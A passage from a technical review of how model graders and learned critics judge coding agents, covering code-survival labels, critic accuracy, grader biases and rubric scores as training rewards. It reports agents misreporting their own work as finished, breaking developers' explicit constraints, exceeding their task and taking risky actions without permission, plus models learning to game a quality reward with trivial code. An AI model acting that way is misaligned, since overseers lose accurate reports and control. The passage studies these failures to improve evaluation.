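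Tang and colleagues also found that in 23% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by calling a task finished when it wasn't. Agents broke a developer's explicit constraints in 38% and went beyond their task in 10%. OpenHands' rubric has no item for misreporting, so it could record a false report only under "other" or through its consequences. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has a model answer 28 yes-or-no questions about each attempt, some of them in OpenHands' wording, and adds questions about reporting. One is whether the agent failed to list passed, failed and untested items separately.

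### Merging and code survival

The critic also needs examples of success. One available sign is whether the project merged the pull request, but using it gives every segment linked to that request the same label, including segments whose work the user threw away before the merge.

Code survival gives each segment its own value. It is the share of the segment's added and modified lines that remain in the final merged change:

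$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{all lines of } c}$$

Here $C_s$ is the set of commits (saved sets of changes) from segment $s$. Suppose the booking agent makes two commits in its first segment. One copies the 40-line formatting function into the export file, and the other renames variables on 10 lines elsewhere. The user then asks the agent to fix the original function instead. In the second segment, the agent deletes the copy and adds 2 lines to the original, and the project merges the result.

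None of the 40 copied lines reach the final change, but all 10 renamed lines do. The first segment's survival is (0 + 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.2, and the second's is 2/2 = 1. Both segments would count as complete successes under the merge label.

The example also shows that survival can reward code that nobody read closely. The 10 renamed lines had nothing to do with the export, yet they count in the agent's favour because nobody objected. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, raises the same problem for a related measure, the share of an agent's code that users commit. That share was 59.4% overall and 65.0% in vibe coding sessions, and the higher figure could mean either better code or less careful users.

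OpenHands' measure also stops at the merge, so it misses the later fixes that Barnett counted. Following code for longer isn't a simple remedy, because the results can depend on the statistical method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines after projects merged them and analysed the data in 88 ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did when the analysis accounted for lines from the same project tending to change together.

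Only 4% of the segments have a survival value, and only 6% have a merge label. To link a commit to a segment, the researchers look for traces in the agent's log, such as the message that appears when it creates a commit. They leave ambiguous cases unlabelled, which avoids false matches but limits the labels to work that ended up in an identifiable pull request. Answers to questions, abandoned experiments and code that a user committed by hand are mostly missing.

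### Training one model on features and outcomes

Wang and colleagues built the critic from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a relatively small model with 4 billion parameters, by adding outputs that estimate the probability of each feature and of success. They trained the feature estimates on every segment and the success estimate on the few segments with a known outcome. Because all the outputs share the same internal calculations, what the model learns about skipped tests from a segment without a known outcome may help it predict success elsewhere.

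The critic estimates success separately instead of adding up its answers for the 24 features, as the formula for *S* would, and nobody sets weights for those features. A low score therefore doesn't show which faults lowered it. The estimates for individual features can suggest reasons, but the score isn't calculated from them.

The critic's main advantage over using o3 directly is speed. In a test on 10 segments, o3 took 17 seconds on average to fill in the rubric and the critic took 1.1 seconds. OpenHands uses the critic while its agent is working, and can automatically tell the agent to continue when the critic predicts that the work is incomplete.

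The critic reads at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments) in these experiments. Segments average 38,000 tokens, but more than a tenth exceed the limit. The researchers shortened those by removing the beginning, which contains the user's request, so the critic may have to judge whether the agent followed instructions it can't see.

### Predicting success in real use

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the critic. Among those trained on survival, the strictest requires every line to survive to count as a success, another requires at least half, and a third predicts the exact share that survives. The table's AUROC column measures how well each critic predicts the outcome it was trained on, using real segments held out from training. The other columns give results on SWE-bench Verified.

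| What the critic learned from | AUROC, real use | Best@8 | Early stopping: gain in points | Early stopping: runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% | 12.9 | 5.12 |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% | 13.7 | 4.13 |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 72.1% | 18.4 | 1.44 |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% | 19.1 | 1.76 |
| Survival (every line) and features | 0.69 | 73.8% | 17.7 | 1.35 |
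| Survival (at least half) and features | 0.54 | 72.1% | 18.4 | 1.48 |
| Survival (exact share) and features | 0.51 | 45.6% | 12.8 | 4.80 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 8 |

An AUROC of 0.69 makes the best critic useful for deciding what to review first, but far too unreliable for deciding what to merge.

On real use, three of the four critics that learned the features did worse than the corresponding critics that didn't. AUROC for merging fell from 0.64 to 0.58. For survival, it rose from 0.65 to 0.69 with the strictest definition of success, but fell to 0.54 and 0.51 in the other two versions. Some of the one gain might be due to chance, since the 1,083 segments behind the survival figures come from at most 386 conversations.

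Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better label because the best critic trained on it scored 0.69, while the one trained on merging and features scored 0.58. Without the features, the scores were 0.65 and 0.64. The scores also measure how well the critics predict different things, so even a large difference wouldn't show which label is closer to good work.

The critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance. In an earlier post about a 32-billion-parameter critic, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, OpenHands hoped that such a model could generalise beyond the benchmark with enough data. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives the near-chance results as the reason to train on real use.

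That advice may be sound, but the experiment is a weak test of whether benchmark success carries over to real work, because the benchmark-only critic also did badly on the benchmark itself, SWE-bench Verified. When it picked one of eight runs, that run succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Its AUROC there was 0.59, but it may only have learned to recognise easy tasks.

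### Choosing among eight runs

The features helped much more with choosing a run. With them, Best@8 rose from 57.1% to 72.1% for merging and from 63.6% to 73.8% for the strictest version of survival. But the version that predicts the exact share fell to 45.6% with the same features, so rubric labels don't guarantee a useful critic.

These percentages cover only the 148 tasks on which some of the eight runs passed and others failed, because the choice of run makes no difference on the rest. The best critic closes 38% of the gap between random choice and a perfect score on those tasks. Over all 500 tasks, it scores 77.8% and random choice scores 73.2%. A company using the critic on all its tasks should therefore expect a gain of about 4.6 points, not the 15.9 points the researchers emphasise.

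Much of the gain may also come from the critic telling two models apart. For each task, four runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. When the best critic chose among only the four Sonnet runs, it beat random choice by 3.9 points, and among only the four Opus runs, by 2.6 points. With four candidates from the mixed pool, the gain was 14.8 points, so the smaller number of candidates can't explain the low single-model gains.

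Opus solved some tasks in the mixed pool that Sonnet didn't, and a critic could do well on those just by preferring Opus's style. Wang and colleagues don't report how often always picking an Opus run would succeed, which would show whether the critic does better than that. Each single-model figure is based on at most 148 tasks, so gains of 2.6 and 3.9 points could easily be chance.

The paper makes a reasonable case that the features protect against one kind of failure. The critic that learned from survival alone gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but lost 8.1 on Opus's. With the features, it gained a little on both. This fits the paper's explanation that a critic with few outcome labels learns the habits of particular models, though the explanation was tested on only two models.

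### Stopping early

The critic can also reduce the number of runs needed. The agent makes up to eight attempts, stopping at the first one for which the critic estimates a chance of success above 0.5. With the best critic, the agent needed 1.35 attempts on average, and the pass rate of accepted runs was 17.7 percentage points higher than that of random ones.

Wang and colleagues describe this as 83% less computing, because 1.35 runs is 83% fewer than eight. But picking a run at random requires only one run. Early stopping uses about 35% more computing than that, which would still be worthwhile for a gain of 17.7 points.

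The gain from early stopping is harder to interpret. The benchmark-only critic chose worse than random among eight runs, yet it gained 12.9 points from early stopping. The critic trained only on survival gained more by accepting the first run it scored well (19.1 points) than by picking its top-scored run of all eight (5.7 points). The researchers don't explain how critics that rank runs so poorly can do so well at early stopping, so Best@8 is the safer evidence for now.

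### Selecting training data

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select examples for training a coding agent. They trained copies of Qwen3-Coder, one of the models from Scale AI's study, to imitate equally large sets of real segments.

| Training segments | Tasks resolved, of 500 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | – |
| Random | 231 | −0.4 |
| Highest scores from the critic | 239 | +1.2 |
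| Every line survived | 252 | +3.8 |

The model trained on the critic's selection resolved six more tasks than the original model. With a standard error of about 2 points on each score, the difference could be luck. Selecting segments by actual survival worked better, which suggests the survival label contains useful information the critic didn't learn. The researchers also propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but this experiment tests only imitation.

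### Faults that matter on benchmarks and in real use

For each feature, the table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments that had it and those that didn't. In real use, success means that the code was merged or survived. On the two benchmarks, it means passing the tests. SWE-Gym is a set of training tasks similar to SWE-bench.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
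|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the goal | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete or broken code | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Skipped tests | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated failed actions | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Didn't inspect relevant code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Ignored instructions | −4 | −6 | −1 |
| Scope creep | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| Files misplaced or unnecessary | −2 | −3 | +6 |
| Risky actions without permission | +19 (16 cases) | 0 | +5 |
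| User asked to undo work | – | – | −13 |

On benchmarks, skipped tests and incomplete code are correlated with failure. A hard task could cause both these problems and the failure, though Wang and colleagues call the patterns "causal-looking". An agent that gets stuck may run out of attempts, leave the code unfinished and never reach the testing stage. The log given to o3 also includes error messages, so its rating for "incomplete or broken code" is partly a guess at the test result.

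In real use, most of these links disappear, and some faults are associated with slightly more success. Scope creep may be one of them because a long, ambitious session gives an agent more chances both to add unrequested features and to produce something worth merging, so the link doesn't show that users like scope creep. Users can also repair unfinished code in the next segment, or keep an extra feature because removing it is more trouble. Wrong labels from o3 would also push the measured differences toward zero.

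The differences are small, and their statistical significance is probably overstated. The tests treat segments as independent, but segments from the same pull request share a merge label and often a user. Rahman and colleagues found that most of their apparent results for Devin disappeared when they corrected a similar assumption.

A team that wants process criteria to predict success should therefore check them against the kind of success it cares about. A weight for skipped tests that predicts success well on SWE-bench would be little help in predicting which of OpenHands' real segments ended in a merge.

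### Faults that a good result doesn't excuse

Other process criteria shouldn't depend on the result. If the booking agent pushes a correct fix to the project's main branch after the user told it not to, the user may keep the code, so its survival is 1. But the agent still broke the instruction and might do so next time with worse code. Risky actions are positively associated with success in OpenHands' data, so a critic trained only to predict success could learn to give them higher scores. Instead of relying on the overall score, a team that uses the critic would do better to set its own limits on risky actions and scope creep and have people check some of the flagged runs.

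A grader has to read the run to find such faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a model couldn't detect faults that left the agent's reply unchanged when it read only the user's request and that reply, but could when told to check each step. But the run also contains the agent's own account of its work, which is why Scale AI hid it from the grader. OpenHands' critic reads that account too, and Wang and colleagues don't test whether a confident agent gets higher scores.

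Process criteria need careful wording because errors are a normal part of programming. Programmers run failing tests on purpose, for example, to see what is wrong. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, has a grading prompt that accounts for this. The grader gives each run seven scores, as far as possible regardless of whether the final tests passed. An error message in the log doesn't lower the scores by itself, but the agent loses points if it ignores the error or submits its patch anyway.

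Some parts of the process can be graded without a model. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used a program to compare 1,136 passing runs by OpenHands' agent with other passing runs on the same tasks. The program labelled 10.7% of them "Lucky Passes", in which the agent kept returning to earlier steps, retried blindly or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model, and ranking models by process instead of pass rate changed some models' positions by as many as five places. However, the label depends on a cutoff the researchers chose, and they didn't test whether lucky runs produce worse patches. An agent that finds an unusual but sensible route could also score low, because the program gives higher scores to runs that resemble earlier successes.

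*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed that process scores differ from final accuracy, but not what the scores add once the result and cost are known. Testing this for OpenHands' features would mean comparing segments with the same outcome and similar cost to see whether those with fewer faults caused less trouble later. Code survival can't show this because it is measured only up to the merge. Later bug fixes, or the time users spent on corrections, would come closer to measuring it.

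## Where model graders err and where they differ from developers

Most of the methods described so far depend on a grader that reads code correctly and judges it by the standards developers use. Several studies have tested this by comparing graders with people. Graders predicted developers' choices between two pieces of code only modestly better than chance, and even the best grader misjudged roughly one in ten criteria on the logs of coding agents. Repeating the grading or using a second model won't expose all of these mistakes, because graders often repeat their own errors and different graders sometimes make the same ones.

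### Predicting developers' choices

Some coding tools show a developer two models' answers side by side and record which one they pick. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had 13 model graders predict about 500 of these choices from each of three settings.

| Setting | What the developer chose between | Source of the choices |
|---|---|---|
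| Completion | Two ways to fill a gap in the file the developer had open | Copilot Arena, an add-on for a code editor |
| Edit | Two rewrites of highlighted code, following a written request | EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of real edits |
| Chat | Two replies to a programming request | LMArena's voting site |

The graders included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to grade, and small reward models that give each answer a numerical score. They received the same code or request as the developer and picked the better answer without a rubric. The graders judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

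The best graders matched the developer on 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits, compared with 50% expected from guessing. These figures count only the pairs where a grader picked the same answer both times.

Accuracy is much lower by a second measure, which evidently counts a choice as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 falls from 68% to 56% on completions and from 54% to 39% on edits, so swapping the answers must have changed its choice on about 18% of the completions and 28% of the edits.

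Some of the disagreement with developers is a matter of taste. When Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 pairs from each setting, the majority agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. With so few pairs, these figures could be off by about 15 points either way. People seem to predict developers' choices better than the graders do on completions, but this is unclear for chat, where the best grader's 67% is close to the annotators' 70%. However, the grader's figure excludes pairs where presentation order mattered, which are probably harder.

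### Verdicts that change with the presentation

The order of two answers can affect which one a grader prefers, even when one of them is wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Swapping the order changed the accuracy of some graders by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tended to favour the second answer. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) also found that, on software tasks such as translating code, graders often contradicted themselves when the order was reversed.

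Rubric graders avoid this problem by scoring each patch separately, but separate scores can fail to distinguish one patch from another. In *CodeJudgeBench*, ten models gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 5, and about half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave the correct answer a higher mark in 46% of pairs, a lower mark in 7% and the same mark in 47%. When the marks differed, it was right 86% of the time. A long rubric should help because it allows finer distinctions, but only if the grader's verdicts on the individual items are correct.

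Verdicts can also change when someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) started with 332 functions that passed their tests and that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had judged correct. They made a small change to each that preserved its behaviour, such as renaming a variable, replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or adding an unused statement. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

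Some of those rejections may be random, since GPT-4-turbo might also have rejected some of the unchanged functions if it had graded them again. Both models are also several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current graders. But the experiment can reveal errors that a repeatability test misses, because a grader could give each version the same verdict every time and still be wrong about one of them.

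The models did better at detecting bugs, rejecting at least 88% of the functions in which Crupi and colleagues had planted one. But GPT-3.5-turbo also rejected about half of the harmless rewrites, so its high rejection rate is weaker evidence that it can detect bugs.

The graders also often rejected human-written code that passed its tests. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the Java functions that passed, but only 53% of the human-written ones. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the difference, because the human functions covered every problem in the set, while each model's passing functions covered only the problems it could solve.

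### What developers and graders value

To find out why graders and developers chose differently, Mittal and colleagues extracted a rubric from each of their three settings. GPT-4o read 90 pairs in small batches and described how the answers differed. Separately, three engineers reviewed 30 pairs and explained which answers they preferred. A language model then merged both sets of observations into ten properties per setting, such as conciseness or error handling.

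GPT-5.1 compared the two answers in every pair on each property, recording which one was better or that they were equal. If its comparison changed when the answers swapped places, the researchers treated them as equal. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each property affects the chance of choosing an answer. They fitted one regression to the developers' choices and another to each grader's, and compared the weights:

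$$\Delta_i = \beta_{\text{grader},i} - \beta_{\text{developer},i}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight of property $i$, and a positive $\Delta_i$ means the grader gives the property more weight than developers do. Suppose two completions differ only in clarity, which has a weight of 0.7 for developers and 0.2 for a grader. Developers would choose the clearer completion 67% of the time and the grader 55% of the time. The difference in weights is −0.5, which matches the difference reported for GPT-5 on the clarity of completions.

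The table lists some of the largest differences.

| Setting | Property | Difference from developers' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Clear, explicit code | Prometheus 2 −0.92, GPT-5 mini −0.58, GPT-5 −0.50 |
| Completion | Code that matches the expected behaviour and logic | GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52 |
| Chat | Solutions with detail specific to the user's problem area | o3-mini −0.74, GPT-5 mini −0.63 |
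| Chat | Detailed explanations of the code | GPT-5 +0.36, o3-mini +0.33 |
| Chat | Completeness and precision | Prometheus 2 +0.94, Llama 3.1 70B −0.61 |
| Edit | Clear, explicit code | DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Skywork Critic +0.49 |

On completions, the graders gave too much weight to functional logic and too little to clarity. In chat, they favoured long explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and solutions that fitted their problem. Other differences depended on the grader. Prometheus 2, a small model trained to grade, gave completeness far more weight than developers did, while Llama 3.1 70B gave it far less. A correction that improves one grader could therefore make another worse.

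One completion task shows the conflict between clarity and logic. For each day, the code must count the consecutive days, ending with that day, on which the share price was no higher than that day's. One completion handles every day in the same loop. The other sets the answer for day one to 1 as an explicit base case, then starts its loop at day two. GPT-5.1 rated the second completion as clearer and the first as closer to the expected logic. The developer chose the second. Of the eight graders whose choice didn't depend on the order in which the completions were shown, five preferred the first, more minimal one.

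The example is debatable. Both approaches can give the right answers, so it is odd for a measure of functional logic to favour the one with fewer special cases. As printed, the developer's choice also passes a starting value to `Stack` in a way that Java doesn't allow. The paper may have shortened the code, but if the graders saw it in this form, they had a good reason to reject it.

Mittal and colleagues grouped the properties from all three settings into 16 themes, 11 of which match established software engineering criteria such as formatting, conciseness and robustness. On 6 of the 11, at least one grader's weight differed significantly from the developers'. With 13 graders, this is weak evidence of widespread bias. If each grader had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on a property, about half of all properties would have at least one false alarm. When the researchers combined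 the graders' weights, only 3 of the 11 themes still showed a significant difference in at least one setting.

The full comparison covers 390 differences (13 graders on 30 properties), of which 35 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. The clarity result on completions is more convincing than most because five graders had significant differences in the same direction. But all five comparisons use the same estimate of how much weight developers give clarity, so if that estimate is too high, every grader will seem to undervalue it.

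The choice of data may have skewed that estimate. The researchers kept only completions where the developer had picked the second option, because people may accept the first one without looking at the other. This sensible precaution also excludes everyone who compared both options and preferred the first. The developers who remain may care more about clarity than developers usually do.

These graders also had no rubric. A grader given the criterion "reuses the existing function" has less room to apply its own preferences, but a model that writes and weights the rubric could reintroduce them. Mittal and colleagues propose giving graders the extracted criteria, but leave that experiment to future work.

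### Misjudging a single criterion

Even with clear criteria, a grader has to find the relevant evidence. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria, each paired with a fixed piece of work and a human verdict. Of these, 843 concern coding agents' trajectories and the rest long research reports. The coding criteria come from OctoBench, whose results varied widely with the choice of grader. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens, about seven times as long as the reports.

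Hired annotators and an internal group independently judged every criterion. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so graders would probably do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

Agents had met 698 of the 843 coding criteria. A grader that passed everything would therefore be right 83% of the time while missing every fault. To prevent this, the researchers gave met and unmet criteria equal weight. The resulting error rate is

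$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria wrongly failed}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria wrongly passed}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

averaged over four categories of criteria. Passing everything, or guessing at random, gives an error rate of 50%. The table shows the rate for nine of the models, calculated from the accuracy that Peng and colleagues report.

| Grader | Error on coding trajectories | Error on research reports |
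|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 48.4% |

Nearly every model did worse on code than on reports. Qwen3.5-27B, which was almost as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 on reports, made far more errors on trajectories. A cheap grader that works well on documents may therefore not work on agent logs. But differences of two or three points between models may be chance, because only 145 of the coding criteria were unmet.

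The best model graders were about as accurate as the human annotators. On coding, the hired annotators had an error rate of 5.2% against the final verdicts and the internal group 13.8%, with GPT-5.4 in between. The comparison favours the humans because the final verdicts came from their own work. Logs of up to 180 turns are evidently hard for both people and models to read.

Graders erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by demanding something that the criterion didn't. One coding criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs with different inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the agent because it had done this for some tests, overlooking others that were still repetitive. Another criterion required the agent to reply in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that replied in English because the user had written in English,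 which is reasonable but contradicts the criterion.

When grading coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. Errors also varied by topic. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misjudged 14% of coding criteria about the requested task but 28% of those about tool use.

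### What reduces these errors

Peng and colleagues tried several remedies with six of the models on a fifth of the data. That subset has only about 170 coding criteria, so small changes in the results are weak evidence.

The clearest result is that every model did worse at grading coding tasks when given four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. Two criteria per request did less harm for most models, though Kimi K2.6 still lost 20 points. On research reports, the effects were small and mixed. Putting several criteria into one request saves money because the grader reads the long log only once, but SWE Atlas has its grader judge one criterion at a time, which looks like the right choice for code.

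Changing the instructions had less predictable effects. When graders were told to pass only work that met the criterion explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B improved by 11.8 points on coding and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but Kimi K2.6 got 9.2 points worse. A more flexible instruction made five of the six models worse on coding. A team would have to test any new wording with the grader it plans to use.

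The third remedy was to grade each criterion several times and take the majority verdict. Five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points on coding and Kimi K2.6 by 3.0, and further votes added little. But GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes, scoring 3.6 points lower with nine than with one.

The reason is that voting strengthens whichever verdict the grader already tends to give. If the chance of a correct verdict is $p$ and the votes are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability

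$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For a criterion with $p = 0.8$, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 90%. For one with $p = 0.2$, they lower it to about 10%, and nine votes lower it to 2%.

On 19.8% of the coding criteria in this experiment, most of GPT-OSS-120B's nine verdicts were wrong. The model was consistently wrong on these criteria, where a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time and a majority of three 6.5%. A majority of nine was never correct, but only because the criteria were selected using the same nine verdicts.

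Those verdicts would have looked trustworthy in a repeatability test. Only about one in ten was correct, so two gradings of the same criterion would usually agree on the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5's near-perfect repeatability in SWE Atlas doesn't rule out errors of this kind.

Votes from different models might catch more mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion, but they didn't test a mixed panel. The errors also aren't entirely independent. If the overlap means the share of two models' combined mistakes that both made, then about a third of each model's errors were shared. That fraction would be closer to an eighth if the models had similar error rates but their mistakes were unrelated.

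### Graders that agree with one another

A team that uses a panel of models may take disagreement among them as a sign that a criterion is unclear, and rewrite it until they agree. Han and Kim tested this approach with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. None of their data concern code, but the procedure could easily be applied to a code rubric.

The researchers first divided the rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues into 75 smaller criteria. All five graders applied these to a practice set and gave reasons for their verdicts. For each quality being graded, the researchers selected the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, up to half of the total and no more than five. Claude Opus 5.5 was then shown the disputed cases and the graders' reasons, but no human ratings, and rewrote each selected criterion once.

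As a control, Claude Opus 5.5 also rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest, since any improvement might have come from adding examples and detail to the rubric. The graders then scored new material with each version.

The table shows agreement before and after the disputed criteria were clarified. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for several raters and for scales such as 1 to 5, measures agreement among the graders. The measure of agreement with people differs from row to row, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

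| Material | Among graders, before | Among graders, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

On the summaries, clarifying the criteria that graders disagreed on raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting randomly chosen criteria left that agreement almost unchanged at 0.572, so disagreement did help to find unclear criteria. But clarification did not clearly change the graders' agreement with the experts' ratings, which moved by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

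Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones on all three kinds of material, though each difference could be due to chance. The interval for the summaries also includes a small benefit from clarification. Three of the five graders come from the same family as the model that rewrote the criteria, so a different panel might give different results.

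Han and Kim have a plausible explanation for the result. An unclear criterion has several possible readings, and a model that hasn't seen human ratings can't determine which one people meant. It picks one, and the whole panel then applies it. In the booking example, graders might disagree about whether a patch that adds a test "edits only files that the fix needs". A model could settle this by rewriting the criterion as "edits only the file that contains the bug". The graders would then all fail the patch, although most maintainers would want the test.

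Different graders can also make the same mistake on a criterion that people find easy to apply. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a medical criterion that a response meets only if it contains no follow-up questions for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed but gave the verdict "true", apparently because it interpreted "criterion met" to mean that the fault was present. SWE Atlas's grading prompt is similarly ambiguous about criteria that describe faults, so several code graders could make the same mistake.

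Shared mistakes of this kind raise agreement between graders without making any of them more accurate. Suppose maintainers find that 30 of 100 patches make unnecessary changes. Two graders each catch 10 of the 30 and correctly pass the remaining 70, so each is right on 80 patches. If they catch the same 10, they agree on every patch and their kappa is 1. If each catches a random 10, they agree on about 87 patches and their kappa is about 0.26. In both cases, each grader's kappa with the maintainers is 0.41.

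The same caution applies to the better agreement after Google's engineers revised their rubrics. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among graders to find unclear criteria, then settling what those criteria mean with a small set of human ratings or the instructions that the original raters received. That would miss the 20 bad patches that both graders passed in the example, so maintainers would also have to review some of the patches on which the graders agreed.

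## Rubric scores as a training reward

A grader that misjudges one criterion in ten may still be useful for choosing among finished patches. Using it for training is riskier because the model also learns from the grader's mistakes. Several companies now reward their coding models for code quality as well as for passing tests. In two controlled experiments, agents resolved 2 to 3 more tasks per hundred when their reward combined test results with a model's score. Neither experiment had people judge whether the code was better.

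### From scores to learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

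Suppose four attempts at the booking bug all pass the tests. If only the tests count, each attempt gets a reward of 1. That is also the average, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though one attempt repaired the shared function and another copied it. If a rubric gives the four attempts 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the differences from it are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Training then favours the first attempt and discourages the last.

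GRPO also divides these differences by the group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

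| Rubric scores | Differences from the average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.50 | +0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 | 0.141 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 | +0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The gaps in the second group are 20 times smaller, yet they affect the model just as much. They could easily be noise, since a patch's score typically varied by 0.020 when Faros regraded it against the same rubric. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor, the code editor company, doesn't divide by the spread because doing so hugely magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

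### Combining tests with a rubric

Tests can replace the two functional criteria in the booking rubric, leaving three quality criteria with a total weight of 4. Patch A, the good fix, meets all three and gets a quality score of 1.0. Patch B works but copies a function and edits unrelated files, so it meets only the criterion about existing tests and scores 0.25. Patch C still crashes, but it is tidy and scores 1.0. The table shows four ways to combine this quality score, $Q$, with the test result, $T$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

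| Method | Reward | Patch A | Patch B (messy, works) | Patch C (tidy, crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | $0.4T + 0.6Q$ | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tests as a gate | $T \times Q$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalties | $T - 0.5(1 - Q)$ | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Separate ranges | $0.8T + 0.2Q$ | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

With the first set of weights, the broken patch C scores higher than the working patch B. This can happen whenever the tests make up less than half of the total weight.

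A gate prevents this, but it gives every failing patch a score of zero. The model then learns nothing from a hard task if all its attempts fail, even if some came close. A working patch that meets none of the quality criteria also gets the same score as a broken one.

On hard tasks where no attempt passes, penalties may give an empty patch the highest reward because it contains nothing to penalise. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that models trained on a single automated quality signal have learned to produce trivial code. Applying the penalties only to patches that pass would remove the empty patch's advantage.

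The last method is also a sum, but with enough weight on the tests to keep passing and failing patches apart. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use this form to train coding agents at the phone maker vivo:

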